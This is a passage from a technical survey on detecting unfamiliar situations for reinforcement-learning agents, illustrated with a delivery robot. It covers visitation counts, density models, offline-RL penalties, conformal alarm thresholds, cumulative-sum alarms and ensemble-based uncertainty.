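Counts can also stay high after the robot loses a skill, because they never fall. The robot might learn to cross the storeroom and later lose the ability while it trains on other floors. The same network weights control its behaviour everywhere, so updates that improve its driving on one floor can worsen it on another.

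One fix is to give old visits less weight. If a visit's weight halves every million steps, 200,000 visits from nine million steps ago count as only about 390. But this also lowers the count for anything the robot learned early and still does well.

Measuring the skill itself is more reliable. In a simulator, engineers can place the frozen policy in states with high counts and record how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in all 60 independent trials, its failure rate in such states is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The alarm can then use these success rates where they exist and the counts elsewhere.

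### When density models prefer foreign data

A low probability from a density model can be a very unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that a model trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs could rate pictures of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10's own test images. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the evidence that Glow, a neural density model, and variational autoencoders often give unfamiliar data higher likelihoods than familiar data.

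A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent, normally distributed pixels, each measured in standard deviations from its training average. The log-density of the image is then a constant minus d²/2, where d² is the sum of the squared deviations. A familiar image has a d² of about 1,000. If fog on the lens moves every pixel halfway towards its training average, d² falls to about 250 and the log-density rises by about 375.

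The density is highest at the average image, but the camera almost never produces it. Nearly all familiar images have ordinary contrast because there are vastly more such images, even though each one is less likely than the average image. Nalisnick and colleagues explained their result similarly, saying that the house numbers varied less than the photographs and lay inside the region that the photographs covered.

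Pseudo-counts can have this problem too, even though they depend on how much the density changes after one more occurrence of the image. Suppose the model learns only the average image, from n = 100,000 examples. One more example moves the average 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the new image. The log-density of that image then rises by about d²/n, which gives a pseudo-count of about n/d².

| Image | d² | Change in log-density | Pseudo-count |
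|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 0 | About 100 |
| Seen through fog | 250 | +375 | About 400 |
| Exact training average | 0 | +500 | Infinite |

An alarm based on these pseudo-counts would rate the foggy view as more familiar than a clear one. Real density models are more complicated, so engineers should check how theirs scores blurred, dark and low-contrast images.

Later work proposed two fixes. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) suggested a typicality test, which flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. In the example, nearly all familiar images have a d² between 900 and 1,100, so the test would catch the fog, but it would miss a foreign image whose d² was 1,000. Ren and colleagues (2019) suggested a likelihood ratio, which compares the density with that of a second model trained to capture only general background features. This largely cancels the effect of those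 features if the second model captures the right ones. Wang and colleagues consider it a basic limitation of both fixes that they rely on likelihood.

A density model can also estimate a state's probability correctly and still give the wrong count. Bellemare and colleagues analyse a model that, after each observation, multiplies every probability by 1 − α and adds α to the probability of the observed state. For a state with probability p, the pseudo-count is p(1 − α)/α. If α is 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far, this is close to the real count. But if α is n^(−2/3), a state with 10,000 visits out of a million gets a pseudo-count of only about 100. Every pseudo-count is off by the same factor, so the states' ranking doesn't change, but an alarm meant to flag states with fewer than 500 visits would wrongly flag this one.

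### Penalties for rare actions in offline reinforcement learning

The largest body of experiments related to count-based alarms comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions itself. Suppose a recorded step earned a reward of 1, and the next state offers two actions: one that appears in the data and has a value of 8, and one that was never tried, which the network wrongly values at 12. With future rewards discounted by 0.9, the agent values the recorded step at 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, when the correct value is 8.2. An agent that could act would soon discover the mistake, but an offline agent bases further estimates on it.

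*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) turns the exploration bonus into a penalty and subtracts it from the value of the next action. Subtracting it from the reward would achieve little, because recorded actions are familiar and have a penalty near zero. With a penalty of 5, the untried action's value falls from 12 to 7, so the agent uses the recorded action's 8 and gets the correct result of 8.2.

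They first considered RND for the penalty. They compared its error on actions recorded from a simulated two-legged walker with its error on actions that they had shuffled between states, drawn at random or altered with noise. The errors overlapped so much that RND was nearly useless for telling the recorded actions from the others. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which reconstructs an action from a compressed version of the state and action, separated them much better, so they used its reconstruction error instead.

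Nikulin and colleagues repeated the RND test and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded from altered actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the target, which may have kept its error high even on familiar data. They couldn't confirm this, because the earlier paper didn't list its final RND settings.

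Yet agents trained with a standard RND penalty still scored poorly. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value network and trained the policy mainly to minimise the penalty. With most target networks, the policy couldn't get its penalty as low as that of the recorded actions. In a small test problem, the penalty's gradient pointed towards the recorded actions only when the policy was already close to them.

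The cause was how the target network combined state and action. Simply joining them into one input gave noisy slopes. The repair was feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which the action passes through the network and the state rescales and shifts a layer of hidden values h:

γ(s) · h + β(s)

With FiLM, the slopes were smooth and the policy learned to choose actions close to the recorded ones. An alarm uses the RND error but not its slope, so it shouldn't need FiLM. The predictor's size does matter for an alarm. Nikulin and colleagues made the predictor about as large as the target, because larger ones sometimes learned to match the target on unfamiliar inputs too.

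Kim and Oh's method, Count-MORL, learns a model of the environment from the dataset, counts state-action pairs with hash codes, and lowers the reward for pairs with low counts. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that such penalties can guarantee a policy's performance if a reliable estimate of the model's error is available. Counts provide such an estimate through the 1/√n bound above. Kim and Oh report that Count-MORL clearly outperformed existing methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets.

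Their guarantee also shows how much a wrong count can cost. Let ε be the largest error that approximate counts cause in the bound for any state-action pair. The model may then overestimate a policy's value by an additional

γR·ε/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an ε of only 0.01 adds 99R, about half the entire range of possible values, which runs from −100R to 100R. If a hash code gives the unvisited flood the dry corridor's count of 10,000, ε is about 0.96, and the guarantee says nothing useful.

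### High returns and good detection

Most of these papers evaluate a penalty by the agent's return. On D4RL, a score of about 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. The table includes DOSER, a 2026 detector by Wang and colleagues. The set of tasks differs between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and penalty | Tasks | Average score | Best competing method |
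|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-CVAE, reconstruction error | 12 locomotion | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| TD3-CVAE, reconstruction error | 12 hand manipulation | 42.6 | 40.3 |
| SAC-RND, RND error with FiLM | 18 locomotion | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| SAC-RND, RND error with FiLM | 6 maze | 76.6 | 83.6 |
| DOSER, diffusion reconstruction error | 9 locomotion | 93.2 | 93.0 |

The TD3-CVAE results average ten training runs per task, and the others average four. Some results varied widely between runs. In one maze, SAC-RND scored 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7.

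DOSER uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It adds noise to an action, removes the noise in one step and measures how far the result is from the original. The difference should be small for familiar actions. A second diffusion model does the same for states. DOSER then predicts which state an unfamiliar action would lead to. It penalises the action if that state is unfamiliar or has a lower value than the state the best familiar action leads to. Otherwise, it encourages the action.

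Wang and colleagues also tested detection itself, which is rare in this literature. They took 5,000 recorded state-action pairs, added noise to the actions to make 5,000 unfamiliar pairs, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the error on familiar data.

| Noise added to action | AUROC | Unfamiliar actions detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 58% | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 97% | 0.9% |
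| 5.0 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.9% |

With the smallest noise, the detector missed 42% of the altered actions despite an AUROC of 0.964. Random noise is a fairly artificial change, and the test altered only actions, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector would flag floods or other unfamiliar states.

Wang and colleagues argue that reconstruction error is more reliable than likelihood. But on data from a mixture of four normal distributions, they found a correlation of 0.97 between reconstruction error and the true negative log-likelihood. If the correlation is also this high on images, reconstruction error could have the same problem with fog.

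Returns are only a rough measure of how well a method detects OOD inputs, because a penalty can work well in training without being accurate. On a dataset that mixes mediocre and near-expert recordings of a simulated running robot, DOSER sets its threshold at the 80th percentile, so it labels 20% of the training actions as OOD. The agent still scored 96.2, but an alarm that flagged a fifth of familiar inputs would be hard to use.

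Data quality also affects returns. SAC-RND averaged 27 on three datasets recorded by random policies and 110 on three expert datasets for the same simulated robots. The penalty steers the agent towards actions that are common in the data, and in the random datasets most of those actions are bad.

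## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

To set an alarm, engineers usually start from the false-positive rate that the robot's operators can tolerate and work back to a threshold.

### Choosing a percentile

1. Freeze the policy and the score. Run the policy in familiar conditions and divide the recordings, by whole episodes, into one group for fitting the score (the count table, for example), one for setting the threshold and one for testing. For each policy, Mittag and colleagues used 30 episodes to fit their detectors, 20 to record how scores normally change over an episode, 20 to set thresholds and 20 for testing.
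2. Make high scores mean unfamiliar, using 1/√N for counts.
3. Sort the scores in the threshold group and choose a percentile. An alarm above the 95th percentile flags 5% of the steps in that group.
4. Measure the alarm rate in the test group. With thresholds at the 95th percentile, 14 of the 15 detectors in Mittag and colleagues' comparison flagged between 4.7% and 5.1% of new familiar steps. A much higher rate suggests that the score has overfitted to the first group or that the episodes differ more than expected.
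5. Repeat the procedure after any retraining.

Step 3 can be harder with counts because many states share the same count. If 8% of familiar states have a count of zero, an alarm at zero flags 8% of familiar steps, and no threshold flags exactly 5%. Coarser cells or a shorter hash code would reduce the share of familiar states with a count of zero.

The alarm rate is also worth measuring after a known change. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024) set thresholds on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, then ran the agent on levels with the coin elsewhere. With a threshold at the pth percentile of the agent's uncertainty, the agent asked for help on very close to p% of steps. So moving the coin hardly changed how often the agent was uncertain, even though the agent often ran past the coin.

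### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction chooses the percentile in a way that guarantees the false-positive rate, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Given n familiar scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 5%, k is 95.

The guarantee follows from how a new familiar score ranks among the 99 old ones, if all 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it has one of the top five ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With fewer than 19 old scores, k is larger than n at this α, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never goes off.

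This 5% is an average over all familiar states. If the robot spends 5% of its time at the junction, an alarm that goes off at every step there and nowhere else satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the alarm detects unfamiliar states, because the calculation uses none.

Steps from the same episode aren't exchangeable, because each score resembles the one before it. Ten thousand steps may contain only a few hundred distinct situations, and a false alarm at one step makes one at the next more likely. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) therefore keeps the data in order, using the earlier part for training and the later part for calibration.

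Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derived a limit on how far dependence can move the false-positive rate from α:

error ≤ 2/n + 3(Θ²/4n)^(1/3)

Θ measures how strongly one random event affects whether later scores fall above or below a threshold, summed over all later steps. The bound shrinks as n grows, but it is loose: with n = 10,000, Θ = 1 and a target of 10%, it allows an error of nearly 9 percentage points. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites another result, in which the loss is of order √(t/n) for a process that becomes nearly independent of its past after about t steps. If t is 100 for the robot, 10,000 recorded steps still allow a loss of around 10 percentage points, up to a constant.

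In practice, it is more useful to measure the alarm rate and work out its uncertainty. Suppose the engineers set a 5% threshold on 50 episodes of 200 steps and then see alarms on 7% of steps in 20 new episodes. If the steps were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m))

where n = 10,000 and m = 4,000 are the numbers of calibration and test steps. This is 0.4 percentage points, so the excess of 2 points would be strong evidence that something had changed.

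To account for dependence, Zhai and colleagues cut the calibration data into blocks and compute the alarm rate in each. They replace α(1 − α) in the formula with the block length times the variance of these rates. If each episode is a block and the rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error rises to 1.3 points, so an excess of 2 points could easily be chance. Their theory assumes that scores behave the same way throughout the sequence, so the method is only approximate for an agent whose scores drift within an episode.

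In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) build a detector from five CVAEs that reconstruct the agent's next state given its current one. They set the threshold so that a fraction δ of the reconstruction errors on familiar transitions falls below it. The detector flags a transition if none of its five errors is below the threshold. They claim this guarantees that the detector catches unfamiliar transitions at a rate of 1 − δ.

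With δ = 5%, however, 95% of familiar errors are also above the threshold, so at least 75% of familiar transitions have all five errors above it and raise a false alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

The threshold is set using only familiar transitions, so the detection claim also assumes that errors on unfamiliar transitions are at least as large as errors on familiar ones. Fog that makes an image easier to reconstruct would violate this assumption. The calibration transitions are also consecutive steps, and the method doesn't correct for their dependence. The detector's overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88 in four simulated environments, but AUROC doesn't depend on δ, so these results don't test the guarantee.

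### False alarms per episode

A false-positive rate that seems low for one step can be high for an episode. Suppose an alarm flags 1% of familiar steps and an episode has 200 independent steps. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

so about 87% of normal deliveries would trigger the alarm. To reduce this to 5%, the engineers would need a rate of about 1 in 3,900 per step, which is hard to estimate from a few thousand recorded steps.

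Dependence between steps usually lowers the share of episodes with at least one false alarm. The average episode still has two flagged steps, but flagged steps tend to occur together. If false alarms come in runs of ten, there are 0.2 runs per episode on average, and only about 18% of episodes have one. In the extreme case, where either all the steps in an episode are flagged or none are, the share is 1%. The rate per step therefore isn't enough to predict how often the robot will interrupt someone.

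Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, solve this by calibrating on episodes. They monitor robots that learned tasks from human demonstrations. To set one of their thresholds, they take the highest score from each successful familiar episode and apply the conformal formula to these maxima. If the episodes are independent, the probability of any false alarm in a new episode of the same kind is then at most α, even when the steps within it are dependent.

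This needs many more recordings, since each episode provides only one score. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 episodes, and a 1% guarantee requires at least 99. Römer and colleagues had only ten for each of their two real-world tasks, so by the same formula they couldn't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. They also trained their novelty detector on the calibration episodes, though they note that the guarantee strictly requires separate data.

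### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare unfamiliar situations are. Suppose 1% of the robot's steps are OOD, and the alarm flags 80% of these and 5% of familiar steps. In 10,000 steps, it flags 80 of the 100 OOD steps and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. If 10% of steps were OOD instead, 64% of alarms would be correct without any change to the detector. AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD steps are, so it would be the same in both cases. Engineers should therefore estimate the share of OOD steps in the building where the robot will work, rather than take it from a test set that is half OOD.

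### Cumulative-sum alarms

An alarm can avoid many brief false positives by requiring evidence from several steps. The cumulative-sum method, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, trace to work by Page in 1954, keeps a running total of how far a score exceeds its normal level:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the score at step t, ν is its normal average and k is the slack, a margin that keeps small fluctuations from adding up. The total starts at zero and never falls below it. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen limit.

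Suppose the robot's normal entropy is 0.3 nats, the slack is 0.2 and the limit is 1.5. If the entropy rises to 0.8 and stays there, each step adds 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the total reaches the limit on the fifth step. A single step at 1.39, the maximum entropy for four actions, adds only 0.89, which is removed over the next five steps if entropy returns to 0.3.

The method doesn't fix entropy's basic problems. If the robot waits at the familiar junction with an entropy of 0.69, each step adds 0.19 to the total and the alarm goes off on the eighth step. In the flooded corridor, where the entropy is 0.22, the total stays at zero however long the robot drives.

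Applying the same sum to a count-based score would detect the flood. Suppose the score is 1 when the visitation count is zero and 0 otherwise, with a normal average of 0.05 and the same slack and limit. Each step in the flood then adds 0.75, so the alarm goes off on the second step.

Engineers can use the conformal formula to set the limit from the highest total in each familiar episode. But accumulating evidence can greatly delay an alarm. Mittag and colleagues tested DEXTER, a detector based on time-series features, with and without a cumulative-sum rule. The rule increased the average delay from 46 steps to 132, and AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.900.

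A moving average is a gentler option. In the same study, averaging the best detector's scores over the last 20 steps raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at a medium level of disturbance, but also increased the detection delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

### Combining entropy and counts

The simplest combinations raise an alarm when either signal passes its threshold or only when both do. Suppose each signal has a false-positive rate of 5%, entropy detects 50% of OOD steps and counts detect 80%. If the two signals are independent, both on familiar steps and on OOD steps, they give these results for 100 OOD and 9,900 familiar steps:

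| Rule | OOD steps missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| Count alone | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Either signal | 10 | 965 | 9% |
| Both signals | 60 | 25 | 62% |

The actual figures depend on how often the two signals fire on the same steps, so engineers have to measure them, but some limits hold regardless of the overlap. An alarm that goes off only when both signals fire can't have more false alarms than either signal alone, so any conformal guarantee on one signal's false alarm rate also holds for the combined alarm. An alarm that goes off when either signal fires can have up to twice as many false alarms as one signal alone, so if each signal has a rate of 2.5%, the combined rate is at most 5%.

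For the robot, the "both" rule flags the heap of chairs but misses the flood, where entropy is low. The "either" rule flags the chairs and the flood, but also the familiar junction.

A rule for each cell of the two-by-two table can respond to these cases differently:

| | High visitation count | Low visitation count |
|---|---|---|
| **Low entropy** | Continue. | Slow down and ask someone to check. |
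| **High entropy** | Continue and record the step. | Stop and ask for help. |

With the same invented figures, the robot stops on 40 OOD steps, slows down on another 40 and continues through 20, recording 10 of those for later review. It also stops on 25 familiar steps and slows down on 470. The robot stops or slows down on the same steps that an alarm based on counts alone would flag, but it stops only when both signals flag a step. Recording the high-entropy steps may also reveal places like the storeroom, which the robot visited often without learning to leave.

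Römer and colleagues tested both simple rules, using RND as the novelty signal and an entropy score for actions. Their policies generate short sequences of future movements but don't give the probabilities of those sequences, so the software estimates entropy from samples. It samples many sequences, sorts the positions at each future time step into small cells, and computes the entropy from the share of samples in each cell. It then adds up each signal over the most recent steps.

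The table shows averages over five tasks, three of them simulated. The constant threshold is set from episode maxima, and the time-varying threshold is a percentile computed separately for each time step. Delay is given as a fraction of the maximum episode length.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
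| Both signals | Time-varying | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal | Time-varying | 100% | 95% | 2% |

With the constant threshold, changing from "both" to "either" caught another 34% of failures but flagged another 44% of successes. The alarm also came much earlier. Römer and colleagues prefer "both" for general use and suggest "either" where a failure could injure someone or damage something expensive.

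The conformal guarantee doesn't cover some of the flagged successes, because they occurred in deliberately changed conditions, such as with blocks of a new size. The researchers also chose how many steps to sum over based on results from these same tasks, so the figures may be optimistic. The figures also measure how well the detector predicts task failures, not unfamiliar inputs, so a correct novelty alarm in a successful episode counts as a mistake.

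### Testing on unfamiliar situations

If engineers choose the hash length and thresholds using recordings of floods, a test on other floods will probably overestimate how well the alarm detects other kinds of shift. They should test the detector on kinds of shift they didn't use for tuning, and report the results for each kind separately. For example, they could tune it on floods and dark corridors, then test it on heaps of chairs and a stuck wheel. If they have no real examples for tuning, they can simulate a shift, as Danesh and colleagues did to set thresholds for agents that ask for help.

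The strength of each disturbance matters too, since nearly any detector can detect a large enough change. Mittag and colleagues set the strengths before running any detector, using only the measured effect on the agent's recorded data. They screened 54 combinations of environment and disturbance and dropped 15 for reasons such as the effect shrinking as the disturbance setting increased.

A useful baseline is an alarm that goes off at random as often as the detector does. At a rate of 5% per step, random alarms go off within 50 steps of a change in 92% of episodes, so a detector that does the same may be no better than chance. Trinh and colleagues found that random requests for help led to better results in CoinRun than equally frequent requests based on any of five scores from the agent's action distribution. Requests based on unusual observations only matched the random ones.

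A detector that raises alarms at random can also have a short delay. If it raises them on 5% of steps, its first alarm comes on average on the 20th step after a change. Ten of the fifteen detectors in Mittag and colleagues' study had longer average delays than this, although their alarm rates on familiar steps were about the same or slightly lower. This is probably because their alarms cluster, whereas random alarms are spread evenly, and because an episode with no alarm counts as a delay lasting until the end. Short delays are therefore good evidence for a detector only if its alarm rate clearly rises after the change.

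Scores can also drift during a normal episode. Suppose the robot's entropy is usually 0.05 to 0.2 nats in the corridor during the first 100 steps and 0.3 to 0.5 nats in the crowded lobby afterwards. If the engineers introduce a fault at step 101 and compare later scores with earlier ones, the AUROC is 1, even if the fault has no effect.

Matched-time testing avoids this by comparing each step after the fault begins with the same step of a normal episode run from the same random seed. Mittag and colleagues report that it reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54 in their earlier benchmark.

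A deployed robot has no matching normal run to compare with, but its alarm can still allow for drift by using a different threshold at each time step. If deliveries vary in length, engineers could instead set a threshold for each part of the task, such as driving through a corridor or waiting for the lift.

Test reports should give the detection delay at the chosen threshold along with the AUROC. AUROC treats all steps after the fault equally, so a detector that reacts only after the robot has been in the water for a minute can still score well. Römer and colleagues use a measure in which a correct alarm is worth less the later it comes. They also found that adding up scores over a whole episode detected failures very late, mostly because failed episodes last longer than successful ones.

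### The transition-irreversibility study

Mittag and colleagues' study shows how a good result can have a different cause from the one its designers intended. Their detector, ACTI, uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state and the same action. The score starts from the difference between two log-likelihoods:

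iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

where s is the state, a is the action, and q_f and q_r are the forward and backward models. Some transitions are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, such as when a robot's foot hits the ground. If they are equally hard in both directions, the subtraction should cancel this difficulty and leave only what is abnormal. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations the difference is from its normal value at that time step, and averages this over the last 20 steps.

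The researchers trained ten policies in each of six simulated environments. The four disturbances in their main comparison were noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the range of readings and a stuck actuator, each at five strengths. ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, at 0.958. The dynamics-model detector by Haider and colleagues reached 0.917.

Even so, ACTI flagged 12.8% of normal steps at thresholds that caught 95% of abnormal ones. If 1% of steps were abnormal, only about 7% of the steps it flagged would be abnormal.

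To find out whether the backward model helped, they built a version with only the forward model and kept the network size, calibration and averaging the same. They planned this comparison before seeing any results. The table shows this comparison and four other changes to the detector, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two rows cover only the middle strength.

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay, in steps |
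|---|---|---|
| Adding the backward model | −0.002 (−0.004 to 0.001) | +2.2 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Giving the models the action | +0.010 (0.008 to 0.011) | −6.4 (−10.6 to −3.2) |
| Adding an occupancy score | −0.001 (−0.003 to 0.000) | +4.7 (2.4 to 8.2) |
| Calibrating at each time step | +0.009 (0.007 to 0.012) | −16.4 (−20.6 to −12.6) |
| Averaging 20 steps instead of 1 | +0.040 (0.036 to 0.044) | +4.0 (3.3 to 4.9) |

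The backward model didn't measurably improve AUROC and made the alarm slower. The forward-only version scored 0.004 higher on the area under the precision-recall curve, a small but statistically significant difference. This curve relates the share of alarms that are right to the share of abnormal steps found. Mittag and colleagues caution that a non-significant difference in AUROC doesn't prove the two versions are equal, but they recommend the simpler, forward-only version.

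They suggest two explanations. Calibrating at each time step may already remove the difficulty that the subtraction was meant to cancel. The two networks also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the second network to add much.

The occupancy score is the study's closest measure to visitation counts, since it measures how far a state and action are from those in normal episodes. On its own, it had an AUROC of 0.862. It is meant to detect when an agent has reached unfamiliar states but each transition is still predictable. The four disturbances may have produced few such cases, so the lack of a gain is weak evidence against adding counts to a transition-based detector.

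The researchers would have overestimated the value of giving the models the action if they had not used matched-time testing and several policies. In a pilot that used one policy and compared scores within the same episode, the measured gain in AUROC was 0.09, about nine times the final figure.

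## How the two signals compare with other detectors

ACTI and most competing detectors rely on models that engineers train alongside the policy. Entropy and visitation counts need less additional training, but entropy misses the flooded corridor, and counts of camera images miss the polished floor. Other detectors catch some of these cases, usually with more computation, but miss others.

### Distance from familiar states

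A distance-based detector scores a state by how far it lies from the training states. Simply measuring the distance to the average training state works badly when readings vary together. In the 20-metre corridor from earlier, the robot's position and the distance to the nearest object ahead normally add up to 20 metres, give or take 5 centimetres. The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account. Mittag and colleagues compute it as

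z = (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ)

where x is the state and μ is the average training state. The matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together, and the small term λI keeps the inverse stable. A deviation adds more to the score in a direction in which the training states hardly varied.

The table applies this and two other scores to the corridor. The reconstruction error is for a simple autoencoder, discussed below.

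| State | Position, distance ahead (m) | Distance to average state (m) | Mahalanobis score | Distance to nearest training state (m) | Reconstruction error (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of empty corridor | 0.5, 19.5 | 13.4 | 2.7 | About 0.01 | 0 |
| Further along, still empty | 16.2, 3.8 | 8.8 | 1.2 | About 0.01 | 0 |
| Crate ahead | 16.2, 1.3 | 10.7 | About 7,500 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Both sensors broken | 30, −10 | 28.3 | 12 | 14.1 | 0 |

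The crate looks more familiar than the start of the empty corridor when measured by plain distance to the average. The Mahalanobis score separates them easily because the sum of the two readings almost never changed in training. It also flags the broken sensors, which score above the familiar states' maximum of about 6.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training states form one roughly elliptical cloud. If the robot works on floors 1 and 3, its average floor is 2. A state in which it has left the lift on floor 2 by mistake would then get a very low score, although the robot has never been there. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest or kth closest stored state, but it has to store the training states and search them at every step.

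Kernel density estimation is even closer to a visitation count. It places a small bump, the kernel K, on each of the n training states and adds them up:

p̂(x) = (1/(nhᵈ)) · (K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h))

Here h is the width of the bumps and d is the number of readings. If K is 1 when every reading in x lies within h/2 of the training state's corresponding reading, and 0 otherwise, the sum is the number of training states in a window around x. This is the grid count from earlier, except that the window is centred on the current state, which avoids the problems caused by cell edges. A smooth K gives closer states more weight.

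All these detectors can use raw readings or a network's hidden features. With raw readings, they don't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so they can flag a state in which the policy is confidently wrong. However, they all share the main weakness of counts, which is that they miss a change in how one state leads to the next if each state is familiar.

### Reconstruction and one-class models

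An autoencoder flags inputs that it can't restore well after compressing them. In the empty corridor, it could compress both readings into one number, the position, because the distance ahead follows from it. The crate breaks this relationship, so the autoencoder restores the readings badly. But the readings from the broken sensors still add up to 20, so a linear autoencoder restores them perfectly. Mittag and colleagues also warn that a flexible autoencoder can restore some unfamiliar inputs with little error.

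A one-class model learns only what familiar data look like. Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, trains a network φ to map every training state close to a fixed point c. Its score is

‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network learns to ignore ordinary variation among familiar states, so a new position along the empty corridor should matter less than a crate. Unlike an autoencoder, it doesn't have to restore every detail of the image. But if the network learns to output c for every input, its training loss is zero and every state looks familiar. To prevent this, designers usually leave out the constant terms in the network's layers and choose a nonzero c. The next section describes agents that ask for help and have used Deep SVDD as an alternative to logit scores.

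### Splitting entropy into ambiguity and disagreement

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction combines ambiguity with disagreement between the networks, as described earlier. The exact split takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose K networks each give probabilities for the same actions, and pₖᵢ is network k's probability of action i. Let p̄ᵢ be the average over the networks. The entropy of the average is

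H(p̄) = −Σᵢ p̄ᵢ ln p̄ᵢ = −(1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ pₖᵢ ln p̄ᵢ

The second form just writes the first p̄ᵢ as an average. Now replace ln p̄ᵢ with ln pₖᵢ − ln(pₖᵢ/p̄ᵢ), which is the same quantity. The sum then splits in two:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + (1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ pₖᵢ ln(pₖᵢ/p̄ᵢ)

The first term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second measures their disagreement as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each network's probabilities from the average of all the networks' probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the networks give the same probabilities.

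Two pairs of networks with two actions show the difference:

| Network A | Network B | Entropy of average | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

In both rows the networks' average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 0.69 nats (the first row's parts add up to 0.70 because of rounding). The networks disagree only in the first row. In the second, each network gives both options equal probability, as a policy might at the familiar junction.

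Policies, though, can disagree even when they have plenty of experience. Without an entropy bonus, network A may end up always turning left at the junction and network B always right, and a million more visits may not change that. Ensembles that predict values or next states avoid this problem because there is one correct answer to learn. At the junction, for example, both routes have the same value.

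Disagreement also fails when all the networks make the same mistake. If none of them learned to distinguish water from wax, they will all assign high probability to going forward in the flood, and both terms will be small.

### Ensembles against dropout

Training several networks takes a lot of compute, and Monte Carlo dropout is designed to get similar information from one. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's hidden units at each training step, which reduces the network's reliance on any single unit. Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training. The software runs the same state through the network many times, with different units off each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

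Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout in *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that estimate Q-values. Their ensemble was a single network with ten outputs, each trained on its own random selection of the data. The outputs shared all the hidden layers, so the ensemble took little more computation to run than a network with one output. Another version of the ensemble added the output of a fixed random network to each estimate. The dropout version learned how many units to switch off, and needed 40 or 80 runs per state.

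In one task, the agent had to walk from the left-hand room of a small grid to a goal in the right-hand room. The researchers then moved the starting area to the right and the goal to the left in steps, until the two had swapped places. In the other task, the agent learned to land a spacecraft on pads in the upper left of the screen, then had to land on pads further and further towards the lower right. In both tasks, the agent's input included the goal, so it could see the changes.

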